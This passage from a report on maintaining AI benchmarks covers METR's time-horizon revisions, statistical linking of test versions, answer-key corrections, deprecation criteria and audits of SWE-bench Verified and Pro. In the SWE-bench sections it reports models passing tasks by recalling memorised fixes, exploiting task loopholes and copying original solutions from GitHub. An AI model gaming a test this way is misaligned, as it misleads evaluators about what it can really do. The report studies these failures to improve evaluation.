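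Publishing items could cause more contamination. The position paper says developers can use published items to filter their training data, and evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access to verified researchers, or delay release. Filtering helps only if developers are willing to do it, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well the other safeguards work. The expense of publishing is easier to justify, because evaluators already have the responses and don't need to run the models again.

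### Too few hard items

A test can also become imprecise for the most capable models even when nothing is wrong with its items. One example is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length, including long ones that the model fails.

Measuring a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, was easier when models could do only short tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete tasks that took a programmer about four minutes, and GPT-5 could complete tasks of about three hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that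 interval covers nearly 11 months of progress. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run each task six times, which would give 30 attempts on the five longest tasks. But repeated attempts are a poor substitute for more tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If Mythos behaves similarly, the 30 attempts provide not much more information than a single attempt at each of the five tasks. A model that can solve half of all 16-hour tasks could easily solve just one of these five, or four of them.

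METR said its suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but that the results were too uncertain for precise comparisons or extrapolation. This isn't saturation in Akhtar and colleagues' sense.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR needs tasks of 16 hours to five days, and asks why it hasn't added more. Part of the reason may be that METR times most tasks by paying skilled professionals to complete them, and uses only the successful attempts. Having three people each complete 20 tasks of 40 hours would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, and any failed attempts would add to that.

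METR published an update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on how well public models perform at work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as more open-ended and, based on estimates of how long people would need, far longer. Using estimates costs less than paying people to finish the tasks, but it makes the time horizon less certain.

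In one of the new tasks, models design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models have plenty of room to improve on this task, but staff have to assess each design by hand, and the results can't yet be used to tell which model is best because every model fails.

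## Revising a test so that old and new scores can be compared

A test's owner can repair many of these faults by correcting answers, removing bad items and adding harder ones. The revised test measures today's models better, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. In January 2026, for example, METR cut its time-horizon estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 because it had changed its tasks and the software that ran them.

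If METR had not changed its tasks, its scores would have stayed comparable, but the test would have become less useful with each new model. Measuring how fast models are improving requires a test that can measure the newest models and a way to compare them with older ones.

### Snapshots, version numbers and change logs

Keeping good records is the easiest way to protect the comparison between old and new scores. Before editing a test, its owner should save a frozen copy of the items, answer key and scoring code that nobody may alter. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, built a security benchmark from 13 public collections of add-ons for AI agents. They froze each collection, noted which revision they had used, and gave every record a permanent identifier. They also kept hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that make later edits easy to detect.

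Every published score should include the test's version number. A change log should list each edit with its date, reason and effect on scores. METR does much of this on its time-horizon page, which has both versions of its estimates, the raw data and a dated list of updates.

Evaluators should also store the models' full outputs, because some changes don't require them to run an old model again:

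| What changes | What to do with older models |
|---|---|
| Answers in the key | Re-score their stored outputs |
| The scoring program or grading model | Score their stored outputs both ways |
| Fewer items | Recalculate their scores without the missing items |
| The wording of an item | Run them again on that item |
| More items | Run them on the new items, or link the two versions statistically |
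| The harness | Run several of them with both harnesses |

The last three rows are harder because developers often withdraw old models.

*DeepFact*, the benchmark for checking AI-written research reports, shows how much an answer key can change. Its team hid claims with known answers among the claims that experts had to judge. Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. The team then let AI models dispute the experts' verdicts:

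1. A model checks every claim and submits evidence wherever it disagrees with the key.
2. An auditor, who may be an expert or another model, compares this evidence with the reasoning behind the current verdict.
3. If the model has the stronger case, the auditor changes the verdict. The accepted changes form the next version of the benchmark.
4. The team scores the model against the new version.

After three rounds with expert auditors, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The rounds took 34.5% of the experts' total time, and each took less time than the one before. Auditing a random three-quarters of the disputes would have saved more time and brought accuracy to 89.5%.

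The key changes so much that a score from the first version isn't comparable with one from the last. The maintenance policy in *DeepFact* therefore requires researchers to report the version used for every result. To track progress over time, they must either use one frozen snapshot throughout or re-score old outputs against a single stated version.

Letting models dispute the answer key introduces a bias, because auditors check only disputed verdicts and so miss any mistake that the model shares with the key. Expert and model were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and auditing corrected none of these. Repeated edits could also fit the key to the way particular models search and reason, which is a real risk because the team plans to have models do most of the auditing in future.

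To guard against this, the policy has maintainers keep checking accuracy on the hidden claims and has experts audit the benchmark again once automated edits have changed the verdicts on 47 of its 944 claims (about 5%).

The 5% threshold is a rule of thumb and seems rather loose. If every edit wrongly favoured one model, that model could gain almost five points before an expert checked the edits. By comparison, the team's fact-checking program gained only 3.8 points when it used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1. A benchmark that has to distinguish models with similar scores probably needs an earlier expert check.

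### Linking two versions with an anchor

When a new model has taken only the new version of a test and older models have taken only the old one, records alone aren't enough to compare their scores. Evaluators also need to link the versions, which means placing scores from both on one scale. Linking requires an anchor, which is either a model tested on both versions or a task included in both.

Examination boards face the same problem when candidates sit different papers in different years. Many use item response theory, a family of statistical models that relates the chance of a correct answer to a person's ability and a question's difficulty. A common version uses this logistic curve:

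p = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(θ − d))]

- p is the chance that the AI model gets an item right.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- d is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals d, p is 50%.
- a is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
- e is a constant, about 2.718.

As an approximation, evaluators can apply the formula to a whole version of a test, with p as the share of items the model gets right. The calculation is easier with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

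p / (1 − p) = e^(a(θ − d))

If two versions of a test have the same slope and differ only in difficulty, each model's odds of a correct answer on the old version equal its odds on the new version times a fixed number. One anchor model, scored on both versions, is enough to find that number. For example, if the anchor scores 80% on the old version (odds of 4) and 50% on the new one (odds of 1), the number is 4. A new model that scores 60% on the new version has odds of 1.5, so its odds on the old version would be 6, which is a score of about 86%.

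1. The anchor's odds are 4 on the old version (0.8 ÷ 0.2) and 1 on the new version (0.5 ÷ 0.5), so the fixed number is 4.
2. The new model's odds on the new version are 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4).
3. Its odds on the old version should be 6 (1.5 × 4).
4. Odds of 6 correspond to a score of about 86% (6 ÷ 7).

The logistic curve converts a score of 75% on the new version to 92% on the old one. Adding the anchor's 30-point drop to every new score would be simpler, but it would push high scores above 100%, turning this 75% into 105%.

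The estimate of 86% depends on several assumptions:

- Both versions measure the same ability.
- Both have the same slope.
- The anchor is exactly the same model in both tests, with the same harness.
- The anchor had no special advantage on either version, such as having seen the questions.

Suppose the last assumption is false because the anchor had memorised some of the old questions, and that it would otherwise have scored 65% on the old version. Its odds there would have been about 1.9, and the new model's linked score would be about 74%. The faulty link therefore puts the new model six points ahead of an older model that scored 80% on the old version without having memorised any questions, when it should be six points behind.

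A difference in slope would also affect the linked score, which would be 90% if the new version's slope were half that of the old one and 83% if it were twice as steep. Evaluators need at least two anchors of different ability to detect such a difference.

Using more anchors also helps evaluators find other problems. If three anchors give fixed numbers of 4.2, 3.9 and 1.5, either something is wrong with the third anchor or the versions measure different things. Evaluators should find out which before they publish a linked score.

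Using several anchors also reduces random error. If each version has 200 items and the answers are independent, the 95% interval around the linked score of 86% runs from about 78% to 91%. With ten similar anchors, it would narrow to about 81% to 89%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the new model's own score.

Good anchors score well away from 0% and 100%, since a model that gets everything right gives little information about how much harder the new version is. At least some should have public weights, because evaluators can keep running those models after companies withdraw commercial ones.

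### One scale for many benchmarks

Linking also works between different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used it to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated measure of general ability.

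Their formula has the same shape as the one for a single item:

score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. The researchers had only 1,324 of the 6,802 scores that would exist if every model had taken every benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks so that the remaining models could act as anchors. A chain of models in between connects an early model to a recent one, even if the two have no benchmark in common.

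The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. For a test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93%.

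Each edition of the index can change an old model's estimate even if nobody has retested the model. A new score affects the estimated difficulty of its benchmark, which affects the estimates for other models tested on it. New benchmarks are especially likely to change the estimates. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

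So far, the changes seem small. OpenAI's o1 model scores 142.3 in one Epoch table and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch has estimated that the best models gain about 15 points a year, so the difference equals roughly ten days of progress. It would matter more when comparing two models released in the same week. Readers should take both models' scores from the same edition, and should never mix index scores with the paper's capability scores, which use different units (o1's is 2.28).

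A bigger weakness is that the method gives each model a single number. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. If the next edition added five coding benchmarks, Claude models would probably rise relative to Gemini models even if neither model family changed. The researchers also took some scores from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, so the harness may account for part of a model's apparent capability.

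The scale still predicts results fairly well where there is enough data. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average.

### METR's new tasks

METR could connect its two versions more directly, because it could run many of the same models on both. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January (METR, 2026), added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Many of the removed or updated tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect.

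METR re-estimated scores for 14 of the 33 models in the original series. It skipped others because developers had withdrawn them, they needed a very different harness, or they had never been near the frontier. For two models, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, it ran the new tasks on the old software before the models became unavailable.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
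| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The larger change was in precision. The upper end of the 95% interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12 because the new version had more tasks long enough to challenge the model.

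METR could partly separate the effects of the two changes because it also ran five models on the old tasks with the new software. On those tasks, Opus 4.5's estimate was 289 minutes with Vivaria, the old software, and 270 with Inspect, the new software. On the new tasks with Inspect, it was 320. The software change therefore seems to have lowered the estimate slightly, while the task change seems to have raised it by more. Both differences are imprecise because results also vary randomly between runs.

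The revision had a larger effect on the trend than on most individual models, because estimates for old models fell while those for new ones rose. Under version 1.0, GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the first GPT-4. Under version 1.1, it was about 61 times. The two models came out 29 months apart, so the implied doubling time fell from about 6.2 months to 4.9. METR's own figures, which use more models, show a similar shift:

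| Period | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The unchanged 196 days in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because the trend behind it mixes estimates from both versions. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it combined their old estimates with the new ones for later models.

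*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, described the main news as a large increase in METR's estimated rate of AI progress, and put growth at about tenfold a year. That is a reasonable middle figure, but the estimate depends heavily on the starting date chosen. A doubling time of 131 days means about sevenfold growth a year, while 89 days means about seventeenfold.

METR offered a more cautious explanation, which was that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and concluded that it needed to define more clearly which kinds of task the test should represent. It still considered the new version better overall.

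A change of this size can affect safety plans. The developer of Wren, the imagined model from the testing schedule, wanted stronger safeguards before any model reached a horizon of 40 hours. With tests every six months, its warning level would be about 12.5 hours if horizons doubled every 109 days, but 9.7 hours if they doubled every 89 days. The developer would have to act earlier because METR had changed its tasks, even though no model had become more capable.

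### METR's corrected curve

In March, METR (2026) reported that it had miscalculated the horizons. The program that fits each model's success curve had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat.

When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, a small error in the steepness of METR's curve causes a large error in the horizon. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks. The curve would reach 50% at nine hours if its steepness were 1, but at about 11.5 hours if its steepness were 0.9.

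When METR removed the penalty on 3 March, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. Its estimates for older models changed less. Both estimates for Opus 4.5 predate this correction, so the corrected values are probably lower.

The correction also lengthens the doubling time, though probably not by much. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double about 8.2 times in two years. If the newest model's horizon fell by 20% and the oldest model's stayed the same, the number of doublings would fall by about 0.3, and the doubling time would rise to about 93 days. That increase of about 4 days is much smaller than the 20-day reduction from the change of tasks.

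METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, varied widely:

- Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of this came from a handful of optimisation tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.
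- Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.
- Changing the model's results to successes on every task under 15 minutes lowered its horizon to nine hours.

In the last result, better performance led to a lower score because failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR found that the 50% horizon generally stayed within its published interval whichever method it used. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that this interval was very wide, from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

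METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction. The task lengths are also uncertain, because people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions and METR estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could take a person anywhere from four to 64 hours.

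In its February 2026 progress report, METR already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, so it had to plan another revision within weeks of finishing this one. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added the longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that progress on some abilities still looked exponential. It is harder to judge whether the pace is the same, because errors in the estimated task lengths could make the trend look faster or slower.

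### Correcting answers in FrontierMath

In June 2026, Epoch AI released version 2 of its FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43.

Readers can easily miss the change. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 98% on "FrontierMath Tier 4" in its opening text and mentions version 2 only in a chart label. A reader could compare this with the best score of about 5% at the July 2025 launch without realising that the two scores come from different versions of the test.

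The corrections could account for only a few points of the rise from 5% to 98%, even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answer keys. A perfect model would then have scored 58% on the original version and 100% on the corrected one. By the same ratio, the model that scored 5% would have risen to about 9%. The assumption is extreme, since the 42% applies to all of FrontierMath and some of the errors may have been less serious.

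The example also shows that correcting an answer key can distort a trend, because the correction adds far more points to a strong model's score than to a weak one's. If Epoch had introduced version 2 without re-scoring older models, progress would have appeared to speed up in June 2026.

### Changing several things at once

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, made a much broader change to its Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The five private tests account for 60% of the total score.

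Several of the tests are also new versions of older ones. For instance, the index now uses 1,000 questions selected from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and the 40 physics problems rated hardest in the second version of CritPt. The company now lists the full Humanity's Last Exam and the original CritPt as legacy tests.

A model could fall from second under the previous version of the index to sixth under version 5.0 for several reasons. It may have memorised public questions and lost that advantage on private ones, it may be worse at the new tasks, or the weight given to each test may have changed. The saturation study of 60 benchmarks found no clear advantage for private tests, although it included only four of them.

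Comparing the model's private and public scores within version 5.0 would be inconclusive because the two sets test different kinds of work. The private tests include nearly all the office work, while the public ones include all the science tasks in a command-line environment. Suppose the model scores 60% on the public tests and 40% on the private ones, while similar models average 58% and 52%. Its drop is 14 points larger than theirs, which is suspicious, but the model might just be better at science. Comparing public and private questions of the same kind would be fairer.

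AA-Briefcase, a private test of office tasks worth 15% of the index, uses Elo ratings, which score models by their results against one another. Unless Artificial Analysis holds some ratings fixed, an old model's rating could change when new models join.

Artificial Analysis could connect the versions by running a group of anchor models on both and publishing each model's two scores side by side. It could also change one category at a time, although replacing outdated tests would then take longer.

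*MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a smaller revision with a similar problem. Scale, a company that produces data for AI developers, runs the MultiChallenge benchmark, which tests how well models handle long conversations. For each task, people write a yes-or-no question about the final reply, and a grading model answers it. In a single update in March 2026, the team switched the grader to Gemini 2.5 Pro, revised 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous, and tested the latest models.

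The new grader agreed with people over five percentage points more often than the old grading system did. That is a good reason to switch, but a more accurate grader can change every score. Suppose 60% of a model's replies are good enough. A grader that wrongly fails 5% of good replies and wrongly passes 15% of bad ones would give the model 63%. A better grader that still failed 5% of good replies but passed only 5% of bad ones would give the same replies 59%, so the model would appear to have become four points worse.

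Gupta and Siegel write that their revisions didn't change the benchmark's basic difficulty. They may be right, but they give no scores for the same model before and after the update. The top three models in the new ranking are only about 2.5 points apart, so even a small effect from the grader could change their order. The leader, Gemini 3 Pro, is from the same family as the grader. It may well deserve first place, but regrading the top models' replies with another company's model would help rule out favouritism.

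The team could separate the effects by scoring one older model four ways. In this invented example, its score falls by only one point overall:

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 55% | 58% |
| New grader | 52% | 54% |

The new grader lowers the score by three or four points, and the revised tasks raise it by two or three. Someone who saw only the first and last figures, 55% and 54%, might conclude that the update made almost no difference. Each change could affect another model's score differently and move that model several places in the ranking. For any task where only the grading question had changed, the team could fill in the table by grading stored replies instead of running the model again.

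## Retiring and replacing a test

Some tests aren't worth repairing, because they have too many faults or measure a skill that no longer matters. Deprecation means publicly withdrawing all or part of a test from current use, with reasons. In July 2025, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, proposed seven criteria for deciding when to do this:

1. Saturation.
2. Contamination.
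3. Statistical bias: the mix of items rewards a shortcut. If nearly every case in a fault-detection test is normal, a model can score well by always answering "normal".
4. Annotation errors: too many answers in the key are wrong, as in MMLU's virology questions.
5. Task obsolescence: the task no longer matters. BIG-bench, an older collection, gives unscrambling letters the same weight as causal reasoning.
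6. Invalidated assumptions: the test no longer resembles real use. One popular test hides a single fact in a long text, while real applications often have to find and combine several.
7. Semantic drift: words or labels have changed their meaning since the designers wrote the test.

San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds. They compare the criteria to case law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones.

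In a partial deprecation, the owner keeps the sound parts of a test and corrects or removes the rest. This often works for contamination and statistical bias, because the owner can delete leaked items or rebalance the sample. Tests with obsolete tasks or invalid assumptions usually need full deprecation. If a test has annotation errors, the choice depends on how many there are.

### What a deprecation report contains

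The procedure has three steps. In the assessment, the owner regularly checks scores, published criticism and complaints from users against the criteria. The owner then writes a report, which should contain:

- who is issuing it and how to contact them
- the name, version and developers of the test
- which parts are affected, and whether the deprecation is full or partial
- the reasons, the evidence and the risks of continued use
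- a timetable
- a replacement or corrected version, if one exists
- advice on how to interpret past scores
- a way to get permission for continued use, such as research or archiving
- a way to appeal, if someone other than the test's developers issued the report

As the last step, the owner announces the decision where the test first appeared, labels the test clearly in catalogues, and contacts people who rely on it for important decisions.

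San Joaquin and colleagues include a hypothetical report retiring the original SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The report gives users six months' notice and directs them to SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner subset of its tasks. Within a year, OpenAI stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified.

### Why flattering tests survive

A company whose model leads a ranking has little reason to announce that the ranking is unreliable. Dropping a test also breaks the series of scores that the company has used to show progress and casts doubt on its earlier claims. Benchmark authors may resist too, because their reputations and software may depend on the test. Other researchers may keep using a test simply because a famous model popularized it.

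San Joaquin and colleagues therefore want outsiders, such as government agencies or industry groups, to be able to deprecate a test when its authors refuse to do so or have run out of money. They suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of deprecated tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies selling models in Europe would then have to update their documentation when a test they had used was added to the list.

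An outside body would need a strong appeals process, since a company whose model has fallen behind has a reason to look for faults in the test. The best protection is to publish the evidence for each reported fault so that others can check it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from public Python projects. A model reads a problem description and edits the code. Automatic checks that the model can't see then test whether the repair works. OpenAI released the test in August 2024 after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers on each.

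On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

Its auditors chose 138 tasks that the o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

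| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The checks require one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| The checks require features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 faulty tasks are 59% of those audited and about 16% of the whole test. The 16% is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so their checks probably accept correct solutions, but some may also accept bad ones.

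Even 16% is a serious problem for comparing the best models. If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

Contamination could have pushed scores above that limit. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. The checks for one of these tasks required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the gain over the previous six months. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original repairs or task descriptions.

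The announcement gave reasons, evidence and an alternative, as a deprecation report should. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it said was imperfect but less contaminated. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

### SWE-bench Pro and the meaning of "broken"

The data company Scale AI launched SWE-bench Pro in 2025 with longer and more varied tasks. The best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of its 731 public tasks, while most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%.

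In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those 731 tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the total), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

Some of the broken tasks can still be passed. If none could, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count of broken tasks, or 65.9% by the engineers'. But one model scored 80.3%, which is about 587 passes. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'.

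Weak checks explain some of these passes, because they let incomplete repairs through. The engineers considered weak checks the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30). That leaves at least 36 passes by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents', on tasks with other faults, such as overly strict checks or misleading instructions. A model could pass those tasks by guessing the hidden requirement or remembering the original repair.

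A model with internet access could also look up the repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

A "broken" task is one whose result doesn't reliably show whether the model did the work. In one task, models had to list the applications on a Mac, keeping names exactly as they found them, but the checks required "Sample" where a model would reasonably write "Sample.app". In another, models had to build a store for frequently used data, and a store that never saved anything would have passed. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, so adding or subtracting 30 points wouldn't correct the 80.3%.

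The number of faulty tasks also depends on what the auditors count:

| Who judged | Tasks | Share of 731 | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | Broken tasks |
| OpenAI's engineers | 249 | 34.1% | Broken tasks |
| Dan and colleagues | 89 | 12.2% | Tasks they removed |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 | 65.7% | Tasks they removed or changed in any way |

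The figure of 480 is high partly because it includes 223 tasks in which only the grading files changed, in some cases to stop the grader from running unrelated checks.

OpenAI has a stake in these tests, because they rank its models against its competitors'. But others had reached similar conclusions. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June. Dan and colleagues include staff of Scale AI, which changed or removed two-thirds of its own benchmark despite having a reason to defend it. The first test OpenAI abandoned, SWE-bench Verified, was its own, which also counts in its favour.

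The episode suggests auditing a replacement before recommending it. OpenAI didn't name another public test after SWE-bench Pro, and called for experienced programmers to write new ones specifically for testing models.

### Repair as an alternative

Dan and colleagues chose to repair SWE-bench Pro. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 tasks that AI and human auditors had flagged. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution tried to solve the task from the new text. They kept the change only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden checks. They cut off internet access during the test and graded each repair on a clean copy of the software.

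The second version has 642 tasks, and the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, solved 99.4% of them. Dan and colleagues removed many of the faults that made high scores hard to interpret, but the new version is nearly saturated. Some of the passes may still come from memorization, since the original repairs predate the models.

Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a command line, was further from retirement. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 needed repair within months of release, even though people and AI models had checked them carefully beforehand. Twelve of the 28 had become faulty because something outside the test had changed, such as a software package or a website. Changes like these will keep causing faults, so one thorough audit isn't enough.

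The repairs changed the scores of the 19 systems tested by up to 12 percentage points, but no system moved more than three places in the ranking. The original test had put the systems in roughly the right order even though nearly a third of its tasks had faults. Its scores, and small gaps between systems, were less reliable than the overall ranking.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

When models master the kind of task in a test, its designers need a different kind of task, because correcting individual items won't help. ARC-AGI's designers have made this change twice. They want puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI, and that require the solver to learn something new.

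| Version | What the solver does | Why the designers built it | How scores rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid | To test learning instead of stored knowledge | About 20% in the 2020 competition, 53.5% in 2024, and 97.5% by July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Does the same with several interacting rules | To require deeper reasoning and make brute-force search less effective | 24% in the 2025 competition |
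| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions | To test exploring, setting goals and planning | Below 1% at launch and 62.7% by September |

The 97.5% and all the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from commercial models, while competition entries had to run with limited computing power, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes. The table therefore makes the rise in scores on the first version look more sudden than it was. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness.

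Each change addressed a weakness in the previous version. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 also added large-scale human testing and made difficulty more consistent across its public and private puzzles. More than 400 people helped calibrate it. A typical puzzle took them about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the first version.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, describes the third version of ARC-AGI as the first major change of format since 2019. The designers suspected that developers had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini 3. The model received grids of numbers without any mention of ARC-AGI or colours, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini had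 been trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

ARC-AGI-3's new format deliberately measures abilities that the earlier versions didn't, and it also scores efficiency, so evaluators can't link its scores to those from the earlier versions. A model's scores on the first and third versions are better read as two separate results than as points on one trend.

### How hard a new test should be

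*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* cites advice from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at launch. He even suggests questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

The logistic curve used for linking gives a rough idea of how much time this buys. On SWE-bench Pro, the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% multiplied the best model's odds of success by about 13 in eight months. At that rate, a test would take this much longer to reach any given high score if it started lower:

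| Starting score | Extra time compared with starting at 23.3% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months |
| 1% | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 18 months |

These are only illustrations, since faulty tasks and copied solutions probably inflated the rise in scores on SWE-bench Pro. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started below 1% and still reached 62.7% in about six months.

However, a very hard test reveals little at first. Suppose two models have true success rates of 1% and 2% on a test with 100 items. The better model would tie or score lower about 39% of the time. If the test measures a dangerous ability, a score of zero might also reassure a developer whose model is one step short of success.

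When no model can solve an item, it is also hard to tell whether the item is difficult or impossible. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in this test that appeared only when strong agents got far enough to run into them. Designers of a very hard test should therefore show that people can solve it, as the ARC Prize Foundation did for ARC-AGI-3.

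Press's range seems sensible for the hardest part of a test, but less so for the whole test. Designers could include easier items or give credit for completed steps, so that the test provides some information from the first day. They could also launch the new test while the old one still distinguishes between the best models. Evaluators would then have a useful ranking during the handover, and some models would have scores on both tests.

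### Uses for a retired test

A test that can't rank the best models may still do other jobs. Nadgir and colleagues criticise the habit of retiring a benchmark as soon as its accuracy scores saturate. They corrected CORE-Bench Hard and tested 20 combinations of model and harness on the new version. The best scored 100% and four others tied at 97.4%, but other measurements still differed:

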